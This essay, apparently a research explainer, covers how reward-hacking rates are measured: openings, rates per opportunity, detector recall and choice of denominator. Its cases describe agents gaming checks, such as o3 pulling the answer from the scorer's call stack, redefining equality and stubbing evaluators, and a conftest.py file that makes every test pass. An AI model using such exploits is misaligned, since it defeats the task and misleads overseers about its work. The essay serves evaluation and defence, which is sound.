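# Measuring reward hacking: rates per opportunity and what detectors miss

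## Why a count of hacks says little on its own

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system satisfies the check that scores a task but defeats the task's purpose. The check nearly always stands in for something harder to measure. Developers who want working code score passing tests, and developers who want helpful conversation score user ratings. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces the problem to this gap between what developers want and what they score, since training reinforces whatever scores well and the best-scoring strategy is sometimes one that nobody intended. In an early case, a boat in a racing game sped in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. Recent cases involve agents, which are language models that write code, run commands and open files, and this often gives them access to the check itself.

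*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 post by the nonprofit evaluator METR, gives a good example. METR had asked o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The scoring program computed the correct answer, ran o3's kernel, compared the two results and timed the kernel. o3's code searched back through the scoring program's chain of function calls, found the correct answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish. As a result, the output was correct and the measured time was close to zero, but neither showed how fast o3's kernel was.

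A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and the transcript is the record of that run. The scorer is whatever turns the run into a mark. METR's scorer had a flaw because it left the correct answer where submitted code could reach it. A flaw like this in a task, its environment or its scorer is an opening, even if no agent ever uses it. Using an opening is a hack, and hacks that work the same way make up a hack type. The kernel belongs with other cases of reading a leaked answer, while two other o3 runs in METR's post belong under tampering with the scorer. In one, o3 redefined the equality operator so that every comparison came out true, and in the other it replaced the evaluation function with a stub that always reported success. A detector is any procedure that labels a run as a hack, whether a fixed rule, a stricter test, a language model reading the transcript, or a person.

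A count of an agent's hacks doesn't by itself show how inclined the agent is to hack, because the count also depends on whether the environment makes a hack available. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which an o3 agent had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte service log, which takes roughly eight tool calls if done honestly. The agent listed the contents of the task folder, noticed a file in which the grader stored the identifiers, and copied them out in two calls. When the agent could not access that file, it solved the task honestly. The model was the same in both set-ups, but only the first adds a hack to the count.

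Developers want to know how often models reward hack because hacks inflate the scores they use to judge progress, and because a hack that succeeds during training makes later hacks more likely. Safety researchers also want to know because, Rogero reports, Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack became much more prone to deceiving, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research.

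### Counts with no denominator

The simplest evidence about how often reward hacking happens is a collection of cases. One of the larger public collections, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, holds 3,607 user-reported incidents of misbehaving AI agents. Its maintainers gather posts from GitHub issues, Hacker News, LessWrong and X (they do not republish the ones from X), and a language model sorts them into categories. The maintainers describe the entries as "Reports, not verified events." The model labeled 217 of them, or 6.0%, as "reward hacking".

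That 6.0% is a share of complaints, not a rate of reward hacking. Nobody knows how many runs produced the 3,607 reports, and users do not post about the sessions that went well. If twice as many people used coding agents next year, the number of reports would probably grow about twice as fast even if no model changed. Reward hacking also has its own selection problem, because the reports come only from people who noticed something wrong. A hack that works passes the check, so a user who relied on the check has nothing to complain about.

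Even the number of hacks depends on what counts as reward hacking. The classifier has separate labels for "metric spoofing" (87 reports) and "test tampering" (45), though most researchers would call both reward hacking. One report can carry several labels, so these two and the "reward hacking" label together cover between 217 and 349 reports, depending on the overlap. The essay of the same title that introduces the collection describes all of it as "over three thousand examples of reward hacking", on the theory that over-eager agents, which override permissions to finish a job, are also chasing the reward that training taught them to chase. That may be a reasonable theory of where the behaviour comes from, but counting this way gives a total more than sixteen times the number of reports labelled "reward hacking".

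More careful curation makes the count of hacks more accurate, but it doesn't reveal how many runs they came from. METR keeps a catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and scores each case for how far the agent overreached and how much it concealed. The 44 entries are useful for seeing what agents are capable of, but they can't be used to estimate how often a user should expect such behavior, because the number of runs without an incident is unknown.

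Even when evaluators know how many runs they examined, they still have to decide what to count. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of the software that runs and scores agent evaluations, found 419 exploit episodes in 456 runs. The episodes occurred in 314 of those runs, 80 of which contained more than one. A writer could accurately report either 92 hacks per hundred runs or hacking in 69% of runs. Most published rates are of the second kind, flagged runs divided by all runs, and this is what "raw hack rate" means from here on.

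### One model on two sets of tasks

Dividing the number of hacks by the number of runs gives a more useful figure than a count, but that rate can vary widely with the tasks. In 2025, METR measured how often an early version of o3 hacked on HCAST, a broad suite of software tasks, and RE-Bench, a small set of problems in AI research engineering. The model hacked in 0.7% of runs across all of HCAST and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually hacked in every run that METR generated.

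These numbers are old and come from an old model. Among the newest results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, the share of runs in which the agent cheated ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. That range is across different models on the same 25 scenarios, while METR found a wider range for a single model.

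METR did not say which figure was o3's rate of reward hacking, but it offered three possible reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to get around and may also have given the model the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may have been harder. The two suites also used different scaffolding, the program that passes a model its instructions and carries out its tool calls.

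METR offered these as guesses and did not test them against one another. Thaman has since found some support for the second guess: models that almost never hacked on standard tasks hacked more on harder variants. He interprets this to mean that the models stay honest while an honest solution is tractable. If he is right, part of o3's 30% comes from the model running out of legitimate ideas rather than trying the exploit first.

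METR also looked for hacks differently in the two suites, a difference it describes but does not list as an explanation. On RE-Bench, staff picked out suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three task families where this turned up hacks. Reading every run uncovered many failed attempts that the scores alone would not have revealed. HCAST caps its scores at 1, so unusually high scores cannot stand out, and METR instead had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, flag suspicious transcripts for people to review. METR warned that it may have missed some HCAST hacks, and when it tried both methods on one set of runs, each missed hacks that the other caught. Reading every run probably finds more hacks than reviewing only flagged transcripts, so some of the 43-fold gap may come from how thoroughly METR searched.

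### Three factors in one number

A little arithmetic keeps these explanations apart. Take a single hack type and suppose for the moment that the detector raises no false alarms. Out of N runs, let O be the number with an opening, H the number in which the agent exploits it, and F the number of those that the detector flags. Then

F/N = (O/N) × (H/O) × (F/H)

or, in words,

flagged share = share of runs with an opening × rate per opening × recall.

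The equation holds for any numbers, because the O's and H's cancel. It is useful because its factors depend on different things. The share of runs with an opening depends mostly on the tasks. The rate per opening is the closest of the three to what people mean when they ask how prone a model is to hack, although it also changes with the difficulty of the task and the wording of the prompt. Recall, the share of hacks of the given type that the detector flags, depends on the detector and on how openly the agent hacks.

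The numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Runs with an opening | Rate per opening | Recall | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: carefully built suite | 5% | 40% | 70% | 1.4% |
| B: leaky suite | 60% | 40% | 70% | 16.8% |
| C: middling suite, more restrained agent | 20% | 10% | 70% | 1.4% |
| D: leaky suite, weaker detector | 60% | 40% | 35% | 8.4% |

In a thousand runs of case A, 50 offer an opening, the agent exploits 20 of them and the detector flags 14. In a thousand runs of case B, 600 offer an opening, the agent exploits 240 and the detector flags 168. The raw rates are twelve times higher in B, but the agent exploits 40% of its openings in both cases. A reader who saw only the last column would also rank the agents in A and C as equals, although one exploits openings at four times the rate of the other. Someone who moved from B to D could report that reward hacking had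 halved, although only the detector had changed.

METR's two published percentages cannot show how much of the 43-fold gap came from openings, the rate per opening or recall. If openings explain the whole gap, with o3 equally likely to use them on both suites and METR equally likely to detect the hacks, then at most about 2.3% of HCAST runs had an opening, because no more than 100% of RE-Bench runs can have had one. That is not absurd for tasks that METR had tried to make robust to cheating. But five times as many openings on RE-Bench, a rate per opening 4.3 times as high and twice the recall would also produce a 43-fold gap. The visible scoring function could both give the agent a usable flaw and make it more likely to use one.

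The simplifying assumption about false alarms is also somewhat doubtful. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and rejected 3, in which the agent had listed a directory but did not use what it saw. METR found that agents on one programming task often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. It counted these attempts as hacks but acknowledged that it was unclear whether they were really cheating. The equation does not account for them, because each is a flagged run with no opportunity to hack.

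With the right experiment, researchers can measure the factors separately. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) does this in a test built on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Half of the questions come with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the flawed reward gives credit for following it. Only those questions allow a hack, so the study computes its hacking rate on them alone; dividing by all the questions would have halved every figure. It reports recall separately, using GPT-5 to judge whether the model's instructions or written reasoning state a hacking strategy. The experimenters could separate the factors because they had placed the hints themselves. Evaluators who work with ordinary benchmarks usually do not know how many opportunities to hack their tasks contain, which is a large part of why so many publish only the product of these factors.

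Reported cheating rates can differ widely even on one benchmark. Cybench is a set of security challenges in which an agent must recover a hidden string. The US standards institute NIST found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs, and a later audit called Meerkat found it in 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, audited 22 models and found it in 37.1% of passes. Kouremetis concludes that the earlier audits badly understated the problem. He may be right, but the hundredfold range doesn't show by how much, because the NIST figure is a share of all logs, the other two are shares of successful runs, and each audit had its own way of finding cheats.

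*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, advises against pooling results of this sort into one rate. It asks researchers to report their unit of analysis, whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs they made, how they decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. Few published rates include all of this information. A reader given only a percentage still needs to know what the evaluators divided by and which hacks their detector missed.

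## What counts as an opportunity to cheat

To calculate a rate per opportunity, evaluators have to decide which runs had one, but researchers use words like "opportunity" for at least four conditions. In Thaman's service-log task, for example, the grader stored the answers in a folder that the agent could read. The first condition is that a flaw exists, which is true as soon as the file is there. The second is that an attacker could exploit it, by finding the file and passing the task with its contents. The third is that the agent under test knows about the flaw, which it won't if it never lists the folder. The fourth is that the agent has a reason to copy the answers, and it may have little if it can do the honest work in eight tool calls.

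The choice between these conditions changes the rate even for the same transcripts. Counting every run with a flaw as an opportunity usually gives a lower rate than counting only the runs in which the agent found the flaw, because the same number of hacks is divided by a larger number of runs.

### Flaws that exist

The broadest way to look for opportunities to cheat is to read the benchmark's code. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that guides a coding agent through this search in three steps. The agent maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, checks the code against a list of eight classes of flaw, and then writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular agent benchmarks.

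Some of these flaws give an agent nothing to exploit by themselves. Unneeded internet access, for example, doesn't help an agent cheat if nothing useful is online, and it matters mostly in combination with other flaws. Most flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from software projects, runs each project's tests in the same container as the agent's patch. PyTest, the program that runs the tests, automatically loads a configuration file called conftest.py, so an agent can add a nine-line file of that name that turns every result into a pass. This flaw lets an agent cheat on nearly every task in the benchmark. With simple exploits like this, BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks.

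A flaw can also exist without any attacker finding it. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways, and submitted them to the tasks' own graders. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks after Rajan replaced the locations of the optima with "not a number". Yet none of Rajan's one-shot attacks had broken any of the five tasks, and a more persistent attacker with an hour per task scored zero on the four it finished. Counting these tasks as opportunities would lower every agent's rate per opportunity, though perhaps no current agent would find the flaws.

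### Flaws that a named attacker can exploit

For this reason most audits check only whether some particular attacker can pass the task without doing it. Rajan's main audit shows how much work it takes to check even this properly. It covers 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all from astropy and django. For each task, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the tests that a fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, labelled as the fix it must not submit. The model then proposed up to three patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug.

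Rajan ran 127 of these patches, leaving out those the model had little confidence in. Twenty-five passed, covering 14 of the 49 tasks. An audit that stopped here would report that 28.6% of the tasks were hackable.

But a model that tries to cheat can end up writing the correct fix, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference solution. Rajan first compared the text and removed five patches that were essentially copies of the reference, including the only passing patches on three tasks. For the remaining 20, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote short programs that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran them on both the patch and the reference. Of these patches, 18 behaved differently from the reference and two behaved the same. That left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%.

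Several of the surviving patches are clearly hacks. One checked whether either of two specific tests was calling it and changed its behaviour only if so. Another returned the same text, "memoryview", for every input of a certain type.

Rajan then repeated the attack with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the reference solution and three times without it. Each Sonnet 5.5 percentage in this table is an average over three runs.

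| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Passing patch behaves differently from the reference | Difference on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, with excerpt | 14 of 49 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, with excerpt | 31 to 33 of 49 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, no excerpt | 22 to 28 of 49 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same throughout, so the rate rose from 22.4% to 57.8% because Sonnet 5.5 found more of their existing flaws. Rajan therefore argues that a hackability rate depends on both the tests and the attacker. A task is counted only if its tests would accept a wrong patch and the attacker finds one. The rate can therefore rise with each new model even if the benchmark doesn't change, and a task that this attacker failed to break may still be hackable. The count also depends on the number of runs. Sonnet 5.5 broke 28 or 29 tasks in each of the three runs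 with the excerpt, but 35 different tasks across all three.

The information available to the attacker matters about as much as the choice of model. An agent in training would not normally see part of the reference solution, so the 32.0% is probably closer to what such an agent could find. Without the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 also had more trouble avoiding the right answer. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 were the reference fix, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see what to avoid. Rajan suggests that the model may have memorised the fixes, or that the shortest passing patch for a small bug is often the correct one.

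The exact percentages are less certain than the increase. A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be a valid fix, so the table's last column counts only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions. Rajan also read the Sonnet 4 patches and found clear hacks on 8 tasks, or 16.3%, but nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5. Still, the stronger attacker has a much higher rate on both the strict and loose measures.

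Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, ran a much larger search using Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as attackers. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks in which agents work at a command line, and added an instruction to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 attempts produced 395 candidate tasks. After further attacks and checks, they confirmed that 331 tasks were hackable, about 18% of the original 1,860, and released 3,632 transcripts of hacks.

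The attackers differed in how often they cheated, even when instructed to. In the second round of attacks, Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 1,027 of 2,462 attempts (42%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38 of 2,163 (2%). Bercovich and colleagues separated hacks from honest solutions using a language model and spot checks, rather than by comparing behaviour with a reference solution, as Rajan did. With so many honest solutions, a lenient or careless judge could change the count a good deal.

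*Terminal Wrench* lists 14 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 as hackable, while BenchJack scored near-perfectly on an 89-task version of Terminal-Bench. Both results can be right because BenchJack could read the benchmark's code and attacked the infrastructure that all the tasks share, whereas *Terminal Wrench* collected exploits specific to individual tasks.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, gives an example of how reading the scoring code can affect cheating. KernelBench scores a program by how much faster it runs than a reference program. An attacker can cheat by slowing the reference down, and one obtained a reported speedup of 93,862 times this way. Attackers who could read the scoring code used this trick twice, while those who could not read it never used it in 49 attempts,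 even though the trick doesn't require seeing the code.

A hackable task can have several openings, so counting hackable tasks can undercount openings. One task in Zhong and colleagues' audit requires the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process, or by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Fixing only one of these would leave the task hackable.

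### Open flaws and used flaws

An attacker instructed to cheat shows what the tests permit. To see what ordinary agents do under such tests, Rajan examined existing transcripts from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks. SWE-smith comes with 5,016 transcripts that were used to train the open model SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers kept each transcript because its patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward.

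Rajan ran 873 of the patches whose text differed from the reference solution. Of these, 169 behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the bug report. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, which is 6.9% of the 873. It considered 91 harmless, often because they differed only in ordering or formatting, and was unsure about 18. A second model, which did not see the first one's verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and marked another 32 as wrong. Both models rejected 6.4% of the 873 patches, and at least one rejected 10.5%. All the reviewers were models, so it isn't clear where in this range a human programmer's rate would be.

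Some of these wrong fixes look more deliberate than others. One patch recognised the random numbers that the test would generate and returned answers from a table, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it was supposed to load, which could easily be an honest mistake. The 6.9% is therefore more useful as an estimate of how often the tests rewarded bad work, since training reinforces a wrong patch whether or not it was deliberate. It is a poor estimate of how often agents deliberately exploited weak tests. Rajan found a similar share, 5.4%, in a second training set, R2E-Gym.

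The 6.9% is a share of transcripts and the 57.8% is a share of tasks from a different collection, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a rate of use. Rajan provides both kinds of figure for DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark. Sonnet 5.5 found hacks for 9 of 112 tasks, with one attempt from an ordinary agent's view and one with the tests visible. Among 1,344 passing patches from five of the highest-scoring models on the public leaderboard, the review confirmed that 12, or 0.9%, were wrong.

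Even these two numbers do not give a rate per opening. Rajan checked the leaderboard patches only on 103 tasks "not already fixed or excluded", which appears to leave out the nine that Sonnet 5.5 had broken. If so, all 12 wrong patches passed on tasks where Sonnet 5.5 had found nothing to exploit. In that case, the tasks an attacker can break are a poor guide to where ordinary agents will get credit for bad work, at least when the attacker makes only two attempts.

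Scores also give little evidence of whether models exploited weak tests. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, models passed the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack in its first run about 29 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap seems to arise because some tasks are easier to pass, honestly or otherwise. Sonnet 5.5 passed only 32 of the 49 tasks by any means, including all 28 hackable ones, and the gap for those 32 is nearly as large, at 27 points. After pooling three attacks, Rajan still found a small extra effect of hackability.

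### What the agent under test knows

An agent cannot deliberately use a flaw that it has not noticed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests how much this matters by planting a file with the answer to a Wordle puzzle on the agent's computer. The file is hidden at six levels of difficulty, from a place where any agent would find it to deep inside a maze of folders, where it is also encrypted. Two of the five models used the file in every run at the easiest level and in no run at any harder level. If every run with a file counts as an opportunity, their rate per opportunity falls from 100% to 0%, even though their willingness to use an answer they had found may not have changed.

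Agents can also learn about cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments. The agents solved programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so they could pass it only by writing code to fit the error. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone.

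In one experiment, each agent worked on two problems in the same conversation. During the first problem, some agents could see a teammate's cheat, labeled as accepted by the system, while others saw an empty record. Everyone saw an empty record during the second problem, where 70% of the agents who had seen the accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others. The model, the rule and the kind of flaw were the same for both groups, so an evaluator who counted only faulty tests would conclude that they had equal opportunities to cheat.

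Knowledge of how to cheat may not explain the whole difference, because an agent that sees an accepted cheat also learns that cheating gets approved. Vaid's other experiments partly separate these effects. Showing lone agents a working cheat, without saying where it came from, raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Approval had a larger effect. Among agents who saw no cheat but read a sentence explaining that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and no such sentence. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated, which approval can hardly explain.

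The gap between 70% and 32% probably reflects both knowledge and permission, and it may not last long. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Agents also did not always copy a cheat they saw. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating spread on one programming problem, but all 3,055 agents working on another followed the rule.

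Not every hack shows that the agent knew what it was doing. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted misleading patterns in the data for machine-learning tasks. A model that relied on the pattern would score well on the public test and badly on a hidden one. When the judges agreed that an agent had hacked, six of the seven agents usually named the shortcut or questioned its validity. Kimi K2.5 showed no such awareness in 47% of its 34 hacks. An agent can rely on a flaw in the data unknowingly, just by fitting the data it received, but it is much less likely to use a file full of answers unknowingly.

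### When the honest route is closed

An agent may know about a flaw and ignore it because it can solve the task properly. In Vaid's problems it can't, because no correct program passes all the tests, yet lone agents cheated only 7% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Evidently, making a task impossible to solve honestly is not enough to make most agents cheat, at least when they have explicit permission to give up.

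Learning that honest work fails does seem to increase cheating somewhat. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents saw a record of six honest teammates whose correct programs had failed, and no cheats. Cheating rose from 0% among agents with an empty record to 14% among those who saw the failures. The record gave them no new method to copy, so the most natural explanation is that their teammates' failures made honest work look hopeless.

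Prasad and colleagues recorded the least hacking on the one task of their three where agents had no honest route to success. The labels in that task were random coin flips, so no honest method could reliably predict them with more than 50% accuracy. The hacking rate was 16.3%, compared with 72.5% and 82.5% on the two tasks that contained a real pattern to learn. If lack of an honest route were the main cause of hacking, the coin-flip task should have had the highest rate. How the judges counted hacking explains part of the result. Agents often read the forbidden test labels and used them to compare models, but the judges did not call this hacking unless the leak ended up in the submitted solution.

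Evaluators should record whether an honest solution was available, but they probably shouldn't make that part of the definition of an opportunity. A stronger model finds fewer tasks hard, so if only hard or impossible tasks counted as opportunities, each model would have a different set. A difference between two models' rates could then come entirely from the difference between their sets.

### Attempts where no opening exists

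A model can also try to cheat when it has no opportunity to do so. In some runs, o3 tried to read an answer file that was missing. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the behaviour looked like something the model might have learned by hacking during training.

There is a good case for counting attempts to read an answer file that doesn't exist. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score on an evaluation, so hacking there matters mainly as evidence of what the model learned in training. A failed attempt is also evidence of this, because the agent didn't know the file was missing and the same code might have worked in another environment.

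The case against counting these attempts is that nothing was hacked. The code did not satisfy the check or raise the score, and an agent that mistakenly believes the answers are part of its materials may not think it is breaking a rule. Counting them also makes the rate per opening meaningless, because it can exceed 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten runs have an opening and the agent exploits it in four. Adding twelve attempts from runs without an opening gives sixteen hacks for ten openings, a rate of 160%.

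Benchmarks differ in which attempts to cheat they count. In the audit for *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, an attempt counts once the agent has executed it and the commands show its purpose, even if the agent later reverses it or a safeguard blocks it. The auditors do not require the agent to have stated its intention, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal. Prasad and colleagues count only exploits that affect the submitted solution. An agent that looks up the answers and then discards them could therefore count as cheating under the *OWE-Bench* rule but not under theirs.

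Reporting the stages separately avoids having to choose one. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,300 runs on software tasks that take agents hours. In 13.8% of the runs the agent took some step towards an exploit, and in 10.2% it submitted work containing a clear bypass of the checks, but none of these bypasses earned a reward. The zero reflects well on the benchmark's defences, but it would be misleading as a description of the agents, because GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

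The rate per opening should exclude attempts made where there was no opening, and these should be reported separately as a share of all runs. A run with a failed attempt on a real flaw did have an opening, so it stays in the denominator, but the failed attempt does not add to the numerator.

This requires evaluators to know whether a task had an opening, which can depend on the type of hack. The run in which o3 replaced the evaluation function appears to come from the same programming task as the missing answer file. If the replacement worked, the task had an opening for tampering with the scorer but none for reading a leaked answer. According to *BenchShield*, evaluators can find many of the conditions that make a hack possible before any agent runs, but the ordinary records of a run almost never show whether an attempt affected the reward, so evaluators have to add their own logging before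 the run begins.

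## Which runs to divide by

Evaluators who know which runs had an opening and which ended in a hack still have to choose what to divide by. Suppose for now that the detector finds every hack and raises no false alarms. As before, N is the number of runs, O the number with an opening, and H the number in which the agent hacks. Let A be the number in which the agent attempts an exploit and P the number that pass the check. For one hack type k, Oₖ is the number of runs with an opening of that type and Hₖ the number in which the agent uses it. Let p be the chance of a hack on one occasion and n the number of occasions.

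| Rate | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Per run (raw hack rate) | H/N | How often does a run on these tasks end in a hack? |
| Per run with an opening (rate per opening) | H/O | How often does the agent exploit a flaw that is there? |
| Per passing run | H/P | How often is a pass unearned? |
| Per attempted exploit | H/A | How often does an attempt to cheat succeed? |
| Per hack type | Hₖ/Oₖ | How often does the agent use this kind of flaw when it can? |
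| At least once in n chances | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, if the chances are independent | How likely is at least one hack over a longer stretch of work? |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, 200 have an opening. The agent attempts an exploit in 50 runs and succeeds in 30. A total of 400 runs pass, including those 30. The 30 hacks are 3% of all runs, 15% of runs with an opening, 7.5% of passing runs and 60% of attempts.

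The first two rates are equal when every run gives the model an opportunity to hack. In one task from *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, the model links two words through a chain of common phrases and then must criticise its own answer. It can always try to raise its score by leaving out the criticism, so every example belongs in both denominators.

### Dividing by passes

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, argue for dividing by the runs that pass. They trained small models on an arithmetic puzzle, combining given numbers to reach a target. The models could also edit the target and the file that tests the answer, and so pass without solving the puzzle. They then tested whether the cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The model saw up to three tests per problem, and a language model judged whether the model had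 cheated on each solution, for example by copying expected answers out of those tests. The hack rate was confirmed cheats divided by solutions that passed the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards.

They argue that reward hacking concerns how a model obtains its reward. A solution that fails the visible tests has neither solved the problem nor exploited the tests, so they consider it uninformative about hacking. If failures stay in the denominator, a model that fails everything has a hack rate of zero and looks honest, though it may only be incompetent.

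This complaint about the raw rate is fair, but dividing by passes creates a similar problem because the number of passes depends on honest skill. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Honest passes | 60 | 10 |
| Hacks | 6 | 6 |
| Hacks per run | 6% | 6% |
| Hacks per passing run | 9.1% | 37.5% |
| Hacks per run without an honest pass | 15% | 6.7% |

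Per passing run, model B looks about four times as prone to hacking as model A, but the whole difference comes from B being worse at the task. In the last row, A has the higher rate. If both models hack only after honest work has failed, A had 40 opportunities and B had 90, and A hacked in a larger share of its opportunities.

Dividing by passes also gives no useful figure for the model that fails everything, because its rate becomes zero divided by zero. Failures can also be more informative than Khalifa and colleagues allow. In Vaid's programming problems, one test had a wrong expected answer, so an agent could pass only by cheating. An agent that cheated 7% of the time and one that cheated 70% of the time would both have a rate of 100% per passing run. An agent that always stopped and reported the faulty test, as an honest agent should, would have no rate.

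Honest skill has a large effect in real data too. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on LeetCode programming problems with a grader that would run the model's own test function if it supplied one. They tried several ways of discouraging this. Under one of them, auditing randomly chosen groups of answers, the model still supplied its own tests nearly every time. They counted a hack only when the solution also failed the real tests. The last row of this table is calculated from the two rows above it.

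| | Easiest third of problems | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied its own tests | 98.6% | 94.0% |
| Solved the problem | 97.5% | 60.3% |
| Hacked | 1.9% | 31.8% |
| Hacks per passing answer | 1.9% | 34.6% |

The model attempted the exploit slightly less often on hard problems, but its hack rate per passing answer was 18 times as high. On easy problems it nearly always wrote a correct solution alongside the fake tests, so the attempt didn't count as a hack. The objection also applies to the rate per opening here. Every answer had the same opening, so the rate per opening equals the rate per run, which rose from 1.9% on easy problems to 31.8% on hard ones. For this model, the share of answers with an attempt is the best of these measures of disposition.

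Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) raise a related objection in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a mathematical study of training on automatic checks. They call the rate per passing run the "hacked share" and point out that it can fall while the number of hacks grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces 10 honest passes and 5 hacks in 100 runs before training, and 60 honest passes and 10 hacks in 100 runs afterward. The hacked share falls from 33% to 14%, but the model hacks twice as often. They therefore design their method for reducing hacking to lower hacks per run.

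The hacked share is still the right figure for deciding whether to trust a set of passing runs, particularly as training data. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 puzzle solutions from o4-mini and, as is common practice, kept those that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but when they fine-tuned it on the kept solutions before the same reinforcement learning, it hacked over 96% of the time. When they removed the hacks before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero.

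### Three headlines from one study

GSO (General Software Optimization) is a benchmark in which agents try to make real software run faster. A patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) gave GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch and the model's patch, and took the majority of several verdicts on whether the model had hacked. Their hack rate is the number of hacked instances divided by the total number of instances.

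On average, 30% of a model's attempts were hacks by this measure. Shetty and Jain found that 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests, which leaves about 12% that failed them. When a patch also had to meet the speed requirement, they found a hack rate of only 1–5%.

A headline could therefore report that models hack in 30% of attempts, in under 20%, or in 1–5%. Of the three, the 30% figure best measures how often models try something illegitimate, while the 1–5% figure measures how often they get credit for it. If a hack has to satisfy the check that scores the task, only the 1–5% count as hacks, and the rest are failed attempts to hack.

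The 18% is a share of all attempts, not just of passing patches. If 60% of patches passed the correctness tests, 30% of the passing patches were hacks; if 36% passed, half were. The choice of denominator matters even more under the strict speed requirement, because few patches meet it. If a hypothetical model succeeded on 10% of tasks, including 4% where it hacked, two fifths of its score would come from hacks. When Shetty and Jain deducted hacks from the scores, o3 fell from second place to sixth and Kimi-K2 from fifth to tenth.

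### Attempts that succeed

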